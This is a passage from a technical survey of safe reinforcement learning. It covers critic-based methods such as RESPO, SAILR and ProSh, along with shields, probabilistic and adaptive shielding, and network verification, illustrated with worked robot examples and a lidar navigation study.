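where V_r and V_c are the expected future reward and cost, λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and p is the estimated probability of failure under the safest policy. If p is near zero, the agent pursues reward with a penalty on cost. If p is near one, some violation is almost unavoidable, and the agent concentrates on keeping the cost low and getting back to safety.

The algorithm learns p from the Bellman equation for f, but multiplies the next state's value by a discount γ so that learning converges. With γ = 0.99, the discount lowers the estimate for fast driving in the aisle from 0.1 to 0.091. If the robot made decisions 100 times as often, with a hundredth of the risk per decision, the true probability would still be about 0.1, but the discounted estimate would be 0.009.

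Ganai and colleagues prove that RESPO converges to a locally optimal policy in a finite problem. The proof requires learning rates on four different timescales, with the critics fastest and the multiplier slowest. A locally optimal policy may still have avoidable violations. The theorem also does not cover the policies produced during training, and Ganai and colleagues leave limiting violations in that period to future work.

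In experiments, RESPO usually earned the most reward of the safe methods. When another method earned more, it had several times as many violations as RESPO. On one running task, RESPO had no violations. In another test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. With RESPO, they never touched the wall, but they did not always keep the required distance from each other.

### SAILR and advantage-based intervention

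*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, which hands control to a backup policy when the learner proposes a dangerous action. A critic estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. SAILR subtracts the probability of failure if the backup policy had control from the start, and intervenes if the difference, called the advantage, is greater than a threshold η. For the learner, an intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1, so it learns to avoid actions that trigger one.

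Comparing actions with the backup matters in states that are already dangerous. If the backup would fail 90 per cent of the time, a rule that blocks every action with more than a 20 per cent chance of failure would block everything the learner proposes. SAILR's rule blocks only actions that are riskier than the backup.

In the aisle, with slow driving as the backup, a second of fast driving has an advantage of 0.019 − 0.01 = 0.009. If η is 0.01, the robot may drive fast all the way. It then adds 0.009 in each of ten seconds on average, which together with the backup's own 0.01 gives the 10 per cent calculated above. SAILR's theorem limits this accumulation. While the rule is active,

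failure probability ≤ q(s₀) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ)

Here q(s₀) is the critic's estimate of the backup's failure probability from the starting state, and σ measures how far the critic may underestimate danger from one step to the next. The probability on the left is discounted, and the factor 1 / (1 − γ) corresponds to the ten seconds.

The guarantee requires a set of known unsafe states that the agent cannot leave, and it is useful only if the backup is safe from the starting state. Wagener and colleagues also prove a bound for using the learned policy after training, without the intervention rule. This bound adds the policy's shortfall from the best return in the modified problem, so it depends on how well ordinary reinforcement learning has worked. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe episodes during training than standard methods.

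A critic error of at most δ in every state adds (1 + γ)δ to σ. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 adds about 0.2 to the bound. An error of 0.005 adds almost 1, so the bound no longer usefully limits a probability.

### ProSh and the accuracy of the critic

In *PROSH* (October 2025), Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli present ProSh, a different method that also depends on the critic. ProSh adds the remaining cost budget to the state, and a backup critic estimates the lowest future cost that the agent could achieve after each action. If the policy's choice would exceed the remaining budget on average, ProSh shifts some probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost.

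Suppose the remaining budget is 2, the policy proposes an action with an expected cost of 5, and the safest action has an expected cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, ProSh gives the safest action a probability of 0.75, because the overall expected cost is then 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this component a shield, although it relies on learned estimates. A shield in the stricter sense checks actions against a known safety model.

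Their theorem applies to every policy during training:

J_c(π) ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where x₀ is the budget at the start of the episode and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. In their experiments γ was 0.995 for cost and the budget was 5 or 10. An error of 0.025 adds 10 to the bound, which is as much as the larger budget. With costs of up to 1 per step, the discounted total can be anywhere from 0 to 200, so this is an error of about one part in 8,000.

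ProSh allows for critic error by subtracting a margin from the starting budget. An error of 0.025 would require a margin of 10, which is the entire budget. Exploration adds another term to the bound. Under ProSh's formula, taking a random action on one step in a thousand adds about 33, while the experiments added noise to every action.

The results were much better than these bounds. On six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each, ProSh kept its average cost under the limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a few steps on the two circle tasks. On the two goal tasks, the average was mostly below the limit, but the spread across runs extended above it. PPO-Saute, a competing method, was safer on the goal tasks but earned very little reward. These runs are good evidence that the mechanism reduces violations early in training. They do not confirm the guarantee, because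 calculating Δ would require the true lowest cost for every state and action.

### How a small error admits an unsafe action

Suppose a rule blocks any action with a predicted failure probability above 1 per cent. If an action has a true failure probability of 1.5 per cent but the critic predicts 0.9 per cent, the error of 0.6 percentage points is enough for the rule to permit an action it should block. A robot that takes the action 100 times has a 78 per cent chance of at least one failure.

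Training a policy to maximise reward also tends to exploit such errors. Suppose 20 actions each have a true failure probability of 1.5 per cent, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Each action has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the check, but the chance that at least one passes is 62 per cent. If these actions earn more reward than the safe ones, training will favour any that pass.

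Errors in these estimates are largest where the agent has little data. Sikchi and colleagues tested this with a moving point whose reward and cost were both its distance from the start. The agent therefore earns the highest return within the budget exactly at the cost limit, where underestimating the cost causes a violation. As they reduced the number of samples for the cost critic, violations by CPO and SDDPG rose quickly, while LBPO was less sensitive.

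Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest a margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy, but setting this margin would still require knowing that accuracy. They cite results in which a critic's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as much data. Such results usually concern the average error over the states in the data, whereas Δ is the error in the worst state, which the agent may never have visited.

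Bounding the error in an unvisited state therefore requires an assumption that does not come from the data, such as that danger changes gradually with position. If the failure probability is at most 0.5 per cent at one point and cannot rise by more than 0.5 percentage points over 10 centimetres, it is at most 1 per cent anywhere within that distance. This assumption is reasonable on an open floor but wrong at the top of a staircase, where the failure probability can rise sharply within a few centimetres.

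A critic can also be designed to overestimate danger. SAILR's theorem allows this, and assigning an untried action the highest possible failure probability always satisfies the theorem's condition for that action. The designer then needs reliable data only on the backup policy and the actions that the agent may take. But wherever the backup policy appears safe, the rule will block every untried action, so the agent never learns which of them were harmless. Shields start from a known model of how the robot moves because such a model can identify harmless actions without a trial.

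## Shields and network verification

If a shield has a complete safety model, a short proof by induction shows that the system stays safe. The proof does not depend on which policy proposes the actions, so it holds for an untrained network as well as a trained one.

### The proof by induction

A robot is d metres from a wall and drives straight towards it at v metres per second. Ten times a second, its controller chooses an acceleration u between −2 (full braking) and 1, in metres per second squared. Because of slopes and bumps, the actual acceleration can be anything from u − 0.5 to u + 0.5. The brakes hold the robot still once it has stopped. The specification is "the robot never touches the wall".

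The robot can be clear of the wall at the next step and still be unable to avoid hitting it, so checking only the next step is not enough. For example, a robot 0.15 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second can coast for one step and still be almost 5 centimetres clear, but it needs at least 0.2 metres to stop, even with the slope in its favour.

The shield therefore works with a smaller set of states, those from which the robot can certainly stop in time. Full braking slows the robot by at least 1.5 metres per second every second, so the stopping distance is at most v²/3. A state counts as verified if v²/3 < d. The shield permits an action only if every state that could follow it, under any disturbance in the range, is also verified. For a robot that is still moving at the end of the step, this means

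0.1v + 0.005(u + 0.5) + (v + 0.1(u + 0.5))² / 3 < d

The first two terms are the farthest the robot can travel during the step, and the last is the distance it may then need to stop. Full braking needs no such check, for the reason given in the second step of the proof:

1. The robot starts in a verified state.
2. Every verified state has at least one permitted action, namely full braking. While the robot brakes, the distance it has covered plus v²/3 never grows, because the real brakes are at least as strong as the formula assumes.
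3. A permitted action leads only to verified states. If the robot is in a verified state at one step, it is therefore in a verified state at the next, and so at every step after that.

Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. It can stop within 0.33 metres, so the state is verified. If it accelerated at full power for one step, it might need 0.55 metres in all, so the shield blocks that action. If there were no disturbance, it would need only 0.41 metres, and the shield would permit the action.

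Krasowski and colleagues prove the general form of this result. A verification step may reject some safe actions, but it must never approve an unsafe one. The second step of the proof uses realizability, because a shield with no permitted action left cannot prevent the system from failing.

For most systems, the verified states can't be described by a simple formula. Engineers can compute a control invariant set in advance, which is a set of states from which some action always keeps the system in the set. Alternatively, at each step the shield can predict every state that the proposed action followed by a backup plan could lead to. It approves the action if all of those states are safe and the plan ends somewhere the system can stay safe indefinitely.

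### Replacement, projection and masking

Shields differ in what happens to an unsafe proposal. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish action replacement, action projection and action masking.

Suppose the robot is still 0.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. It can accelerate at 1, coast at 0 or brake at −2 metres per second squared. The shield permits coasting and braking. The table gives the probability of each action after shielding.

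| Method | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Replacement by a fixed safe action (braking) | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Replacement by a random permitted action | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Projection to the nearest permitted action | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Masking | 0% | 75% | 25% |

In *replacement*, the shield substitutes a safe action for the unsafe one, and the two need not be similar. Using a fixed safe action requires little computation because the shield does not have to find all the permitted actions. Using a random safe action instead gives the agent more variety to learn from.

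*Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses and scales up the probabilities of the rest. This is easy with a short list of actions but hard with a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues propose mapping the whole range onto a smaller one with the same centre. In this state the robot may accelerate at up to 0.39, so the range from −2 to 1 would shrink to −1.39 to 0.39. If the policy chose to coast, the robot would brake gently, and if it chose full braking, the robot would brake less hard than that. At the edge of the verified states, where only full braking is safe, no safe range with the same centre exists.

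*Projection* changes the action as little as possible. If the policy asks for an acceleration of 1, the shield reduces it to just under 0.39. Designers often formulate the limit with a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the edge. The action has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where the designer chooses κ > 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall ever more slowly, so it never gets below zero.

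For the robot, h = d − v²/3 works. In the example state, h is 0.167, and with κ = 5 the inequality requires the robot to brake at 0.75 or more. With κ = 10, the robot may accelerate at up to 0.5. That exceeds the 0.39 from the earlier check because the inequality applies only at a single instant, while the controller holds each action for a tenth of a second. A real controller therefore needs some extra margin.

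The inequality is linear in the action for many mechanical systems, so a computer can find the nearest permitted action quickly. Finding a suitable h is hard, especially when obstacles move. Another form of projection, based on model predictive control, searches at every step for a sequence of actions that ends in a known safe set. If the search fails, the system continues with the last plan the search found.

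Projection can choose an action at the edge of what the shield permits, and a bump can then leave the robot in a state where only full braking is safe. Krasowski and colleagues saw the range of permitted actions shrink like this when an agent proposed several unsafe actions in a row. Small rounding errors also sometimes left their optimiser without a solution, so projection needed a backup.

### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

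Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, PPO with continuous actions, and PPO with discrete actions) and ran each configuration with ten random seeds. All the shields for a given task used the same set of verified states. The drone was subject to random disturbances within a known range.

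The algorithms without a shield still had violations during training after their performance had levelled off, while the shielded agents had none at any time. Shielded agents also earned more reward early in training and converged about as fast as the others or faster, probably because they had fewer actions to explore. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned the most reward on the quadrotor task and intervened least.

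The absence of violations confirms that the shields worked as designed, but it is not evidence about real drones, because the simulator drew its disturbances from the range that the shields were built to handle.

When a shield changes an action, the designer also has to decide what the agent should learn from the step. The agent can learn as if its own proposal had produced the result, with or without a penalty for triggering the shield, or it can learn from the action the shield executed, or from both. On average, penalizing the agent for triggering the shield gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with both replacement and projection.

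The algorithms differ in ways that are not visible in the averages. The table shows results for the trained quadrotor policies over 30 test episodes, with random replacement as the shield. Each cell gives the average reward (closer to zero is better), followed by the rate of violations or interventions.

| Algorithm | No shield (violations) | Shield (interventions) | Shield and penalty (interventions) |
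|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 / 94% | −0.39 / 23% | −0.28 / 10% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 / 0% | −0.13 / 2% | −0.11 / 0% |
| TD3 | −0.90 / 95% | −0.19 / 12% | −0.21 / 13% |
| SAC | −0.88 / 96% | −0.15 / 5% | −0.15 / 5% |

Discrete PPO had no violations in these tests even without a shield. The penalty did not help TD3 or SAC with random replacement, but it helped both when the shield used a fixed safe controller instead. TD3's reward rose from −0.26 to −0.20, and SAC's interventions fell from 17 to 4 per cent.

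Learning from the executed action was a poor choice for PPO, which assumes that its data come from its own policy. With random replacement, continuous PPO trained this way needed the shield on 86 per cent of steps.

A shield, which provides the proof of safety, can be combined with a soft constraint that penalizes the robot for proposing actions the shield blocks. In the two-route example, a small penalty can be enough to discourage those proposals. Suppose a shield blocks the short route and sends the robot along the long one. The robot then earns 8 whichever route it proposes, so it has no incentive to stop proposing the short one. If the designer subtracts 1 point for each blocked proposal, proposing the short route earns only 7. Without a shield, the collision penalty had to exceed 200 because it applied on only one trip in a hundred, whereas the intervention penalty applies every time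 the robot proposes the short route. If the designer sets the intervention penalty badly, the robot may learn a worse policy, but the shield still prevents the collision.

### Probabilistic shielding

A hard guarantee requires a limit on every disturbance, but some systems have unbounded disturbances or no risk-free action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Its shield needs a finite model with the transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, whereas ProSh, a later method from the same group, relies on a learned critic.

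The shield first calculates the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from each state. The usual algorithm, value iteration, starts at zero and approaches the answer from below, so it underestimates the danger if it stops early. In the warehouse aisle from the discussion of safety critics, the safest policy, driving slowly, has a failure probability of 1 per cent, but value iteration would give 0.4 per cent after ten rounds. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that also computes an upper bound.

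The shield then adds a risk allowance to the state, which is the probability of failure the agent is still permitted. With each action, the agent also chooses an allowance for each possible next state. The average of these allowances must not exceed the current one, and each must be at least the upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from that state.

Suppose the limit for the aisle is 5 per cent. A second of fast driving hits a shelf with probability 0.01 and leaves the robot in the aisle with probability 0.9. If q is the current allowance, the next allowance in the aisle is at most

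(q − 0.01) / 0.9

The robot's remaining allowed failure probability falls from 5 per cent to 4.4, 3.8, 3.1, 2.4 and 1.5 per cent over five seconds of fast driving. A sixth second would reduce it to 0.6 per cent, less than the 1 per cent that slow driving needs, so the robot may drive fast for that second only with probability 0.59. If it does so with that probability and then drives slowly, its total failure probability is exactly 5 per cent. The simple threshold rule let the total reach 10 per cent in the same aisle.

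Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and allowance keeps the failure probability within the limit, during training and afterwards. They also prove that restricting the agent in this way does not exclude the best safe policy if the calculated risks are exact. If the calculated risks are close but not exact, the loss in reward shrinks as the calculation improves, provided some policy is safe with a margin.

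In tests on small grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man, PPO with the shield stayed within the limit throughout training. It clearly outperformed PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which learned to stay within the limit but had difficulty earning reward. But where the fastest route was too dangerous, shielded PPO took much longer to converge than PPO without a shield.

The guarantee is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If fast driving hits a shelf with probability 0.02 per second instead of 0.01, and is correspondingly less likely to reach the dock, the probability of failure in the first five seconds alone is 8.2 per cent.

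### Adaptive shielding

A designer who does not know exactly how a system behaves can assume the worst case, but the shield may then be needlessly strict. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that can become less strict as the system gathers measurements. Its main example is a train that must stop before a given point, and the proof for the train has the same structure as the proof for the robot.

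The designer writes down equations of motion with unknown quantities, such as the true braking strength, and sets initial bounds on those quantities. The designer then uses a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to help establish safety for all values within the bounds. This proof is done once, before the system runs. While the system is running, the shield substitutes better bounds into the formulas already proved safe.

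Suppose the floor is level, and the robot's full braking rate is an unknown constant of at least 1.5 metres per second squared. The robot measures the rate 25 times and gets an average of 1.9. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is 0.04. The shield can then use a lower bound of 1.9 − 4.75 × 0.04 = 1.71, which has a one in a million chance of being wrong. At 1 metre per second, this reduces the stopping distance the shield must allow for from 33 to 29 centimetres.

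Each new bound uses up part of a total error allowance, ε, typically about one in a million for the whole run. When the allowance runs out, the shield keeps its current bounds and the guarantee still holds. Feng and colleagues prove that the system remains safe with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the real environment fits the equations and the assumed measurement noise.

The agent may decide how to weight measurements, but only without seeing their values. If it took a separate bound from each of 25 measurements and kept the most favourable, the chance of an error would be about 25 times as high as stated. The shield also never reuses a measurement at a later step, because the robot's path may already depend on what it measured.

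The method can also handle quantities that vary from place to place, such as the slope of a track. The designer then has to supply a limit on how quickly the slope can change, so that a measurement at one point also bounds the slope nearby, though less tightly.

### Proving a property of the network

A shield has to run whenever the system does. Engineers can also try to prove that the trained network's outputs are acceptable without a shield. They specify a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and a verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region. Testing can cover only some of these inputs, because there are infinitely many.

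A very small network is enough to show the method. It takes the distance d and speed v, and computes

h₁ = max(0, v − d)

h₂ = max(0, v + d − 1)

u = 0.05 − 3h₁ + h₂

Real networks combine many thousands of such max functions, called ReLUs. The property to prove is that the robot brakes (u is negative) whenever d is between 0.5 and 0.6 and v is between 0.8 and 1.

The simplest verifier calculates the range of each quantity in turn. In this region h₁ is between 0.2 and 0.5, and h₂ is between 0.3 and 0.6, so the output is at most 0.05 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.05. This bound neither proves the property nor identifies an input that violates it, because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which occur at different speeds.

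Splitting the region in two solves the problem. The upper bound is −0.05 for speeds from 0.8 to 0.9 and −0.25 for speeds from 0.9 to 1, so the property holds throughout. If the region extended to a distance of 0.7, the verifier could find a counterexample, a specific input that violates the property. At d = 0.7 and v = 0.8, the network outputs 0.25 and the robot accelerates.

That counterexample is harmless because a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second has plenty of room when it is 0.7 metres from the wall, so the property was stricter than necessary there. The property is useful between 0.5 and 0.6 metres, because a robot that moves at up to 1 metre per second and does not accelerate always reaches another verified state.

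But the property does not cover the network's behavior at other distances. To prove that the robot never hits the wall, engineers have to show that the network chooses a permitted action in every verified state the robot can reach. The proof by induction then works without a shield.

Verifying large networks is hard. An exact verifier may have to consider whether each ReLU's output is zero or positive, and 100 ReLUs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Many combinations are impossible, and good software rules them out early, but a verifier can still run out of time before it has checked the whole input region.

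In 2024, Corsi, Amir and colleagues proposed verification-guided shielding, which combines the two approaches. A verifier divides the inputs into regions where the network is safe and regions where it may not be, and the shield runs only in the regions that may be unsafe. If the safe regions have been formally proved safe, the induction still holds, because the network chooses permitted actions there. If the verifier only sampled a region, the guarantee there is statistical.

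Combining a shield with network verification is meant to save computing time while the system runs, because the shield runs only in regions the verifier has not proved safe. The saving depends on how much time the system spends in those regions. Suppose the verifier proves 940 of 1,000 regions safe, but the robot spends 30 per cent of its time in the other 60 because they lie close to walls. The shield then runs 30 per cent of the time, not 6 per cent.

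### Verification results as a training cost

Verification can also guide training. After each round, a verifier estimates the fraction of the input region that violates the property, and the algorithm adds that fraction to the cost. This gives the agent information about dangerous situations that its episodes may never have reached.

This is still a soft constraint, and an update that removes violations in one region may create them in another. If an earlier version of the network was verified in 90 of 100 regions and a later version in 95, the later version may still be unsafe in some of the original 90. Only a new verification of the final network can prove which regions are safe, and that proof is valid however the network was trained.

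Training can use the verifier's upper bound as the cost, instead of the fraction of violations. In the small network, no input between 0.5 and 0.6 metres violates the property, so a cost based on violations is zero and has no effect. The upper bound for the undivided region is 0.05, and training could lower it by reducing the constant in the last formula. With a constant of −0.01, the verifier could prove the property without splitting the region.

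The verified region would then be larger for the same amount of computation, although the network already braked at all of these inputs. Training can therefore enlarge the verified region by making the network easier to analyse, without making it safer there. It may also reduce reward, since the robot would now brake slightly harder throughout the region.

### Wrong models, scale and caution

The most serious objection to all these proofs is that they require a model, which may be wrong or unavailable. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the model can be much simpler than reality if its disturbance range is wide enough to cover the difference. Engineers can test whether the range includes all the behaviour they have recorded. Passing this test is evidence for the model, but the recordings may omit some conditions, such as a wet floor.

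A system can also check its model while running. Fulton and Platzer, whose work Krasowski and colleagues describe, add a monitor that compares each actual movement with the model's predictions. In a later version, the designer supplies several models, and the guarantee holds if at least one of them is correct throughout.

A monitor may detect the error too late. Suppose the robot's brakes slow it by only 1 metre per second every second instead of the assumed minimum of 1.5. If it starts to brake from 1 metre per second at 0.34 metres from the wall, the monitor detects the problem after one step. By then the robot is 0.25 metres from the wall but needs 0.41 metres to stop. If it had started to brake at 0.6 metres, it would have 0.51 metres left and could still stop. Testing the brakes well away from the wall would therefore make the monitor much more useful.

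The proof also assumes that the robot's measured position is correct. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the shield has to treat the wall as 5 centimetres closer than the reading. If the robot used a camera instead, engineers would have to establish such an error limit for the whole vision system.

The second difficulty is scale. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute verified sets of states of almost any shape, but it becomes impractical above about four state variables. The quadrotor in the benchmark has six, which describe its position, speed, angle and rate of rotation. Other methods scale better because they approximate the set with simpler shapes, but they may leave out many safe states. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 publications on provably safe reinforcement learning and observed that few of them deal with complex high-dimensional systems or real-world use.

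The usual way to keep the model small is to leave out whatever does not affect safety. In the Pac-Man experiment, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ignored the coins, since only the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost determine whether they meet. This left more than 100,000 states, which was manageable. Including the coins would have doubled that number for each coin. The simplification is sound only if the omitted details do not affect safety, which is easier to establish in Pac-Man than in traffic.

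A shield can be so cautious that the system becomes useless. If the designer of the wall-approaching robot allows for disturbances of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the guaranteed braking rate falls to 0.5, and the distance needed to stop from 1 metre per second rises from 0.33 metres to 1 metre. With an allowance of 2, the disturbance could cancel the brakes, so the shield could not verify any moving state and would never let the robot start. An adaptive shield can recover from bounds that are too loose, but only if its initial bounds guarantee some braking. Otherwise, the robot can never drive and test its brakes.

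## One navigation task with a penalty, a constraint and a shield

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) used a task in which a simulated robot has to cross a room it has never seen without hitting anything. They trained policies with a collision penalty and then tested them with and without a shield.

### The robot and its reward

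Each episode starts with a new arrangement of the robot, its target and some stationary rectangular obstacles. The robot has no map. Its lidar, which measures distances with beams of light, takes 23 readings about 15 degrees apart. The robot also receives its own position and heading and the target's location. At each step, the policy chooses how far to turn and then how far to drive, forwards or backwards.

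The reward is +1 for reaching the target, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for every other step. These values determine how much collision risk is worth taking to save steps. Suppose a short cut saves n steps but has a probability q of causing a collision, which would end the episode. A collision lowers the return by 2, the penalty plus the lost reward for the target, while the saved steps raise it by 0.01n. The short cut therefore increases the expected return if q is below 0.005n. If it saves ten steps, that limit is 5 per cent, so even a policy that maximises this reward perfectly might collide regularly.

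Kim and colleagues trained policies with PPO for 500 episodes. Averaged over five training runs, the trained policies reached the target in 98.1 per cent of episodes and collided in 1.2 per cent.

### Collisions with and without the shield

The team then ran five policies 500 times each. Experts A and B were fully trained, while Moderates A and B came from an earlier stage of training. The fifth policy, Unsafe, was Expert A without its lidar readings, so it could not detect the obstacles, although the shield still could.

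The collision shield blocks movements that its rules classify as leading to a collision. The full shield also stops the robot from repeating itself. In the last column, the full shield replaces a blocked action with the permitted action whose turn is closest to the turn the policy selected. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that reached the target, followed by the percentage that ended in a collision.

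| Policy | No shield | Collision shield | Full shield | Full shield, closest turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Unsafe | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The columns compare the same policies with and without a shield, which is good evidence that the shield prevented the collisions. More training did not clearly prevent them. Moderate A collided less often than either expert, though the difference is within the variation between groups of runs.

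With the collision shield alone, the experts reached the target about as often as before. The robot stopped hitting obstacles but often moved back and forth in front of them until time ran out. The rule against repetition raised the success rate by two or three percentage points. That gain is small compared with the variation between groups of runs, but it appeared in all four policies with visual input.

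The shield had an advantage over the policies because its designers gave it the robot's dimensions and exact equations of motion, which PPO had to learn about from collisions. The team added the shield only after training, so it could not prevent collisions during the 500 training episodes.

### What a cost budget would allow

A designer could also train the robot under a cost budget. Kim and colleagues accept that constrained reinforcement learning can make a policy much more reliable, but say its guarantees are typically empirical and its benefits hold only in expectation.

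Suppose each collision has a cost of 1. A collision ends the run, so a policy's expected cost is the probability that a run ends in a collision. Each of the two experts collided in about 15 of its 500 runs, which gives an expected cost of about 0.03. Both would therefore meet a budget of 0.05 without a shield, despite those collisions.

### When the shield has no action to offer

Kim and colleagues write realizability, the requirement that the shield always has a permitted action, as a condition on every observation o and every shield memory h:

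for all o and h, there is an action a such that φ(a, o, h) holds

φ stands for all the shield's rules together. The designer cannot choose o or h, so the condition has to hold for the worst combination of the two.

A robot that is not touching anything can satisfy the collision rules by standing still. The rule against repetition prevents it from standing still again after doing so once. The shield stores the robot's last L positions and actions and divides the possible positions and actions into grid cells. If the robot is in the same position cell as at a stored step, it may not choose an action from the action cell it used at that step.

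A simpler case shows how such a rule can become impossible to follow. A robot moves along a line with four regions, can reach any region in one step, and may not occupy a region again for i steps after visiting it. If i is 3, it can visit the four regions in turn and start again. If i is 4, it has no permitted region left after visiting all four, even though each restriction could be met on its own.

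Kim and colleagues ran the shielded robot for 500 episodes with each of nine settings before checking any of the settings formally. The table gives the number of episodes in which the shield found no permitted action.

| Memory L | Action grid of 3 | Action grid of 5 | Action grid of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 steps | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 336 | 30 | 0 |

A coarser grid makes more actions count as repeats, and a longer memory makes them count as repeats for longer. With the finest grid, the shield never ran out of actions, whatever its memory length. But the formal check showed that the setting with a memory of 100 steps and a grid of 30 was not realizable, meaning that some combination of lidar readings and remembered actions leaves the robot with no permitted action.

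Such a combination can be rare enough for tests to miss. Suppose the collision rules leave actions in 20 different cells at a certain position. A 13-step memory cannot rule out all 20, but a 100-step memory can if the robot keeps returning to that position and tries each one. A policy that is making progress towards its target will seldom do this. Even 500 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

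The formal check can also be too strict. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, it considers every combination of readings and memory, including some that a shielded robot could never reach. A negative result therefore proves that no action satisfies the rule for some combination, but not that the robot will ever encounter that combination. The unreachable combinations don't weaken a positive result, because if the rule can be satisfied for every combination, it can be satisfied for all those the robot reaches.

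For their other experiments, the team used a setting that had passed the check. They report it as a memory of 30 steps and a grid of 13, which is not among the nine settings in the table. They probably swapped the two numbers.

### Making the check finish

If a rule can refer to earlier values of a continuous quantity, such as the robot's previous position, realizability may be undecidable, which means that no method is guaranteed to reach an answer.

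Kim and colleagues avoid this with rules that calculate which region the robot will enter next from its current position and proposed action, rather than comparing its current position with the last one. The rules then record only whether the robot is in that region. Because there are finitely many regions and a limited number of steps to remember, the check always finishes.

This requires a model that predicts the robot's next position exactly, whereas the shields for the wall-approaching robot allowed for a range of disturbances. The team says that in practice a partial model often suffices if it covers everything relevant to safety.

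### The collisions that the lidar missed

The Unsafe policy still collided in about 1 per cent of runs under the full shield. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to partial observability, which means the readings do not describe everything around the robot.

The shield's rule for driving forwards shows how this can happen. Let W be the robot's width, H the distance from the lidar to the robot's front, and l a reading at an angle θ from straight ahead. The obstacle that the beam has hit is l sin θ to the side and l cos θ ahead. If it lies in the robot's path, the robot has to stop short of it:

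if l |sin θ| ≤ W/2, then distance driven + H < l cos θ

Suppose the robot is 40 centimetres wide, H is 10 centimetres and the robot can drive up to 50 centimetres in one step. A box stands 50 centimetres ahead of the lidar, with its left edge 16 centimetres to the right of the robot's centre line. The robot's right side is 20 centimetres from that line, so the robot will hit the corner of the box after driving 40 centimetres.

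No beam lands on that corner. The beam at 15 degrees passes just to the left of it and hits the side of the box, 60 centimetres ahead. The beam at 30 degrees hits the front of the box 29 centimetres to the right of the robot's centre line. The rule ignores that reading because the robot will not pass there. The shield therefore lets the robot drive almost 50 centimetres, and the robot hits the box.

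The proof held in this example. The shield had a permitted action available, the action satisfied every rule, and the robot moved exactly as the equations predicted. But the proof covers a specification about lidar readings, and the designers wanted one about obstacles. The false assumption was that an obstacle in the robot's path always produces a lidar reading there.

The four sighted policies had no collisions under any of the shields, probably because they steered around most obstacles and seldom met one that fell between beams. The blind policy constantly drove at obstacles. It had no collisions under the collision shield alone, perhaps because it was often stuck, whereas the rule against repetition sent it to more places. A sighted policy could also hit an obstacle between beams, so its lack of collisions depends partly on its own steering, although the shield's guarantee was supposed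 to hold for any policy.

Kim and colleagues say that more lidar sensors would prevent these collisions. More beams would help, but the number needed depends on the obstacles. In the example, doubling the number of beams changes nothing, because the new beam at 22.5 degrees hits the box 21 centimetres to the right, just outside the path. With a beam every 5 degrees, one would land 18 centimetres to the right and the shield would stop the robot in time. A thinner obstacle could still fit between those beams. To prove that a given number of beams prevents collisions, the designers would need to assume a minimum obstacle size and widen the path that the shield checks accordingly.

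### Particle World

In the team's other experiment, the shield has access to the position of everything that could collide, so there is no such gap. Four agents in Particle World, a simple simulated environment, must reach the opposite side of a map while keeping a minimum distance from one another. Any collision ends the episode.

Without a shield, four trained models collided in 34 to 47 per cent of episodes and succeeded in 53 to 66 per cent. With the shield, none collided, and they succeeded in 93 to 97 per cent.

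Nobody had trained these models to avoid one another, so the size of this improvement is weak evidence about how a shield compares with training for safety. The experiment is more useful as a contrast with the lidar robot, because here the shield could observe everything its specification covered, and it eliminated the collisions without lowering performance.

### Follow-up work

Writing requirements for the navigation task that were both reasonable and realizable was a "major bottleneck", according to Kim and colleagues. In the first version of their paper, they also list the time needed to compute a safe alternative action as an open problem.

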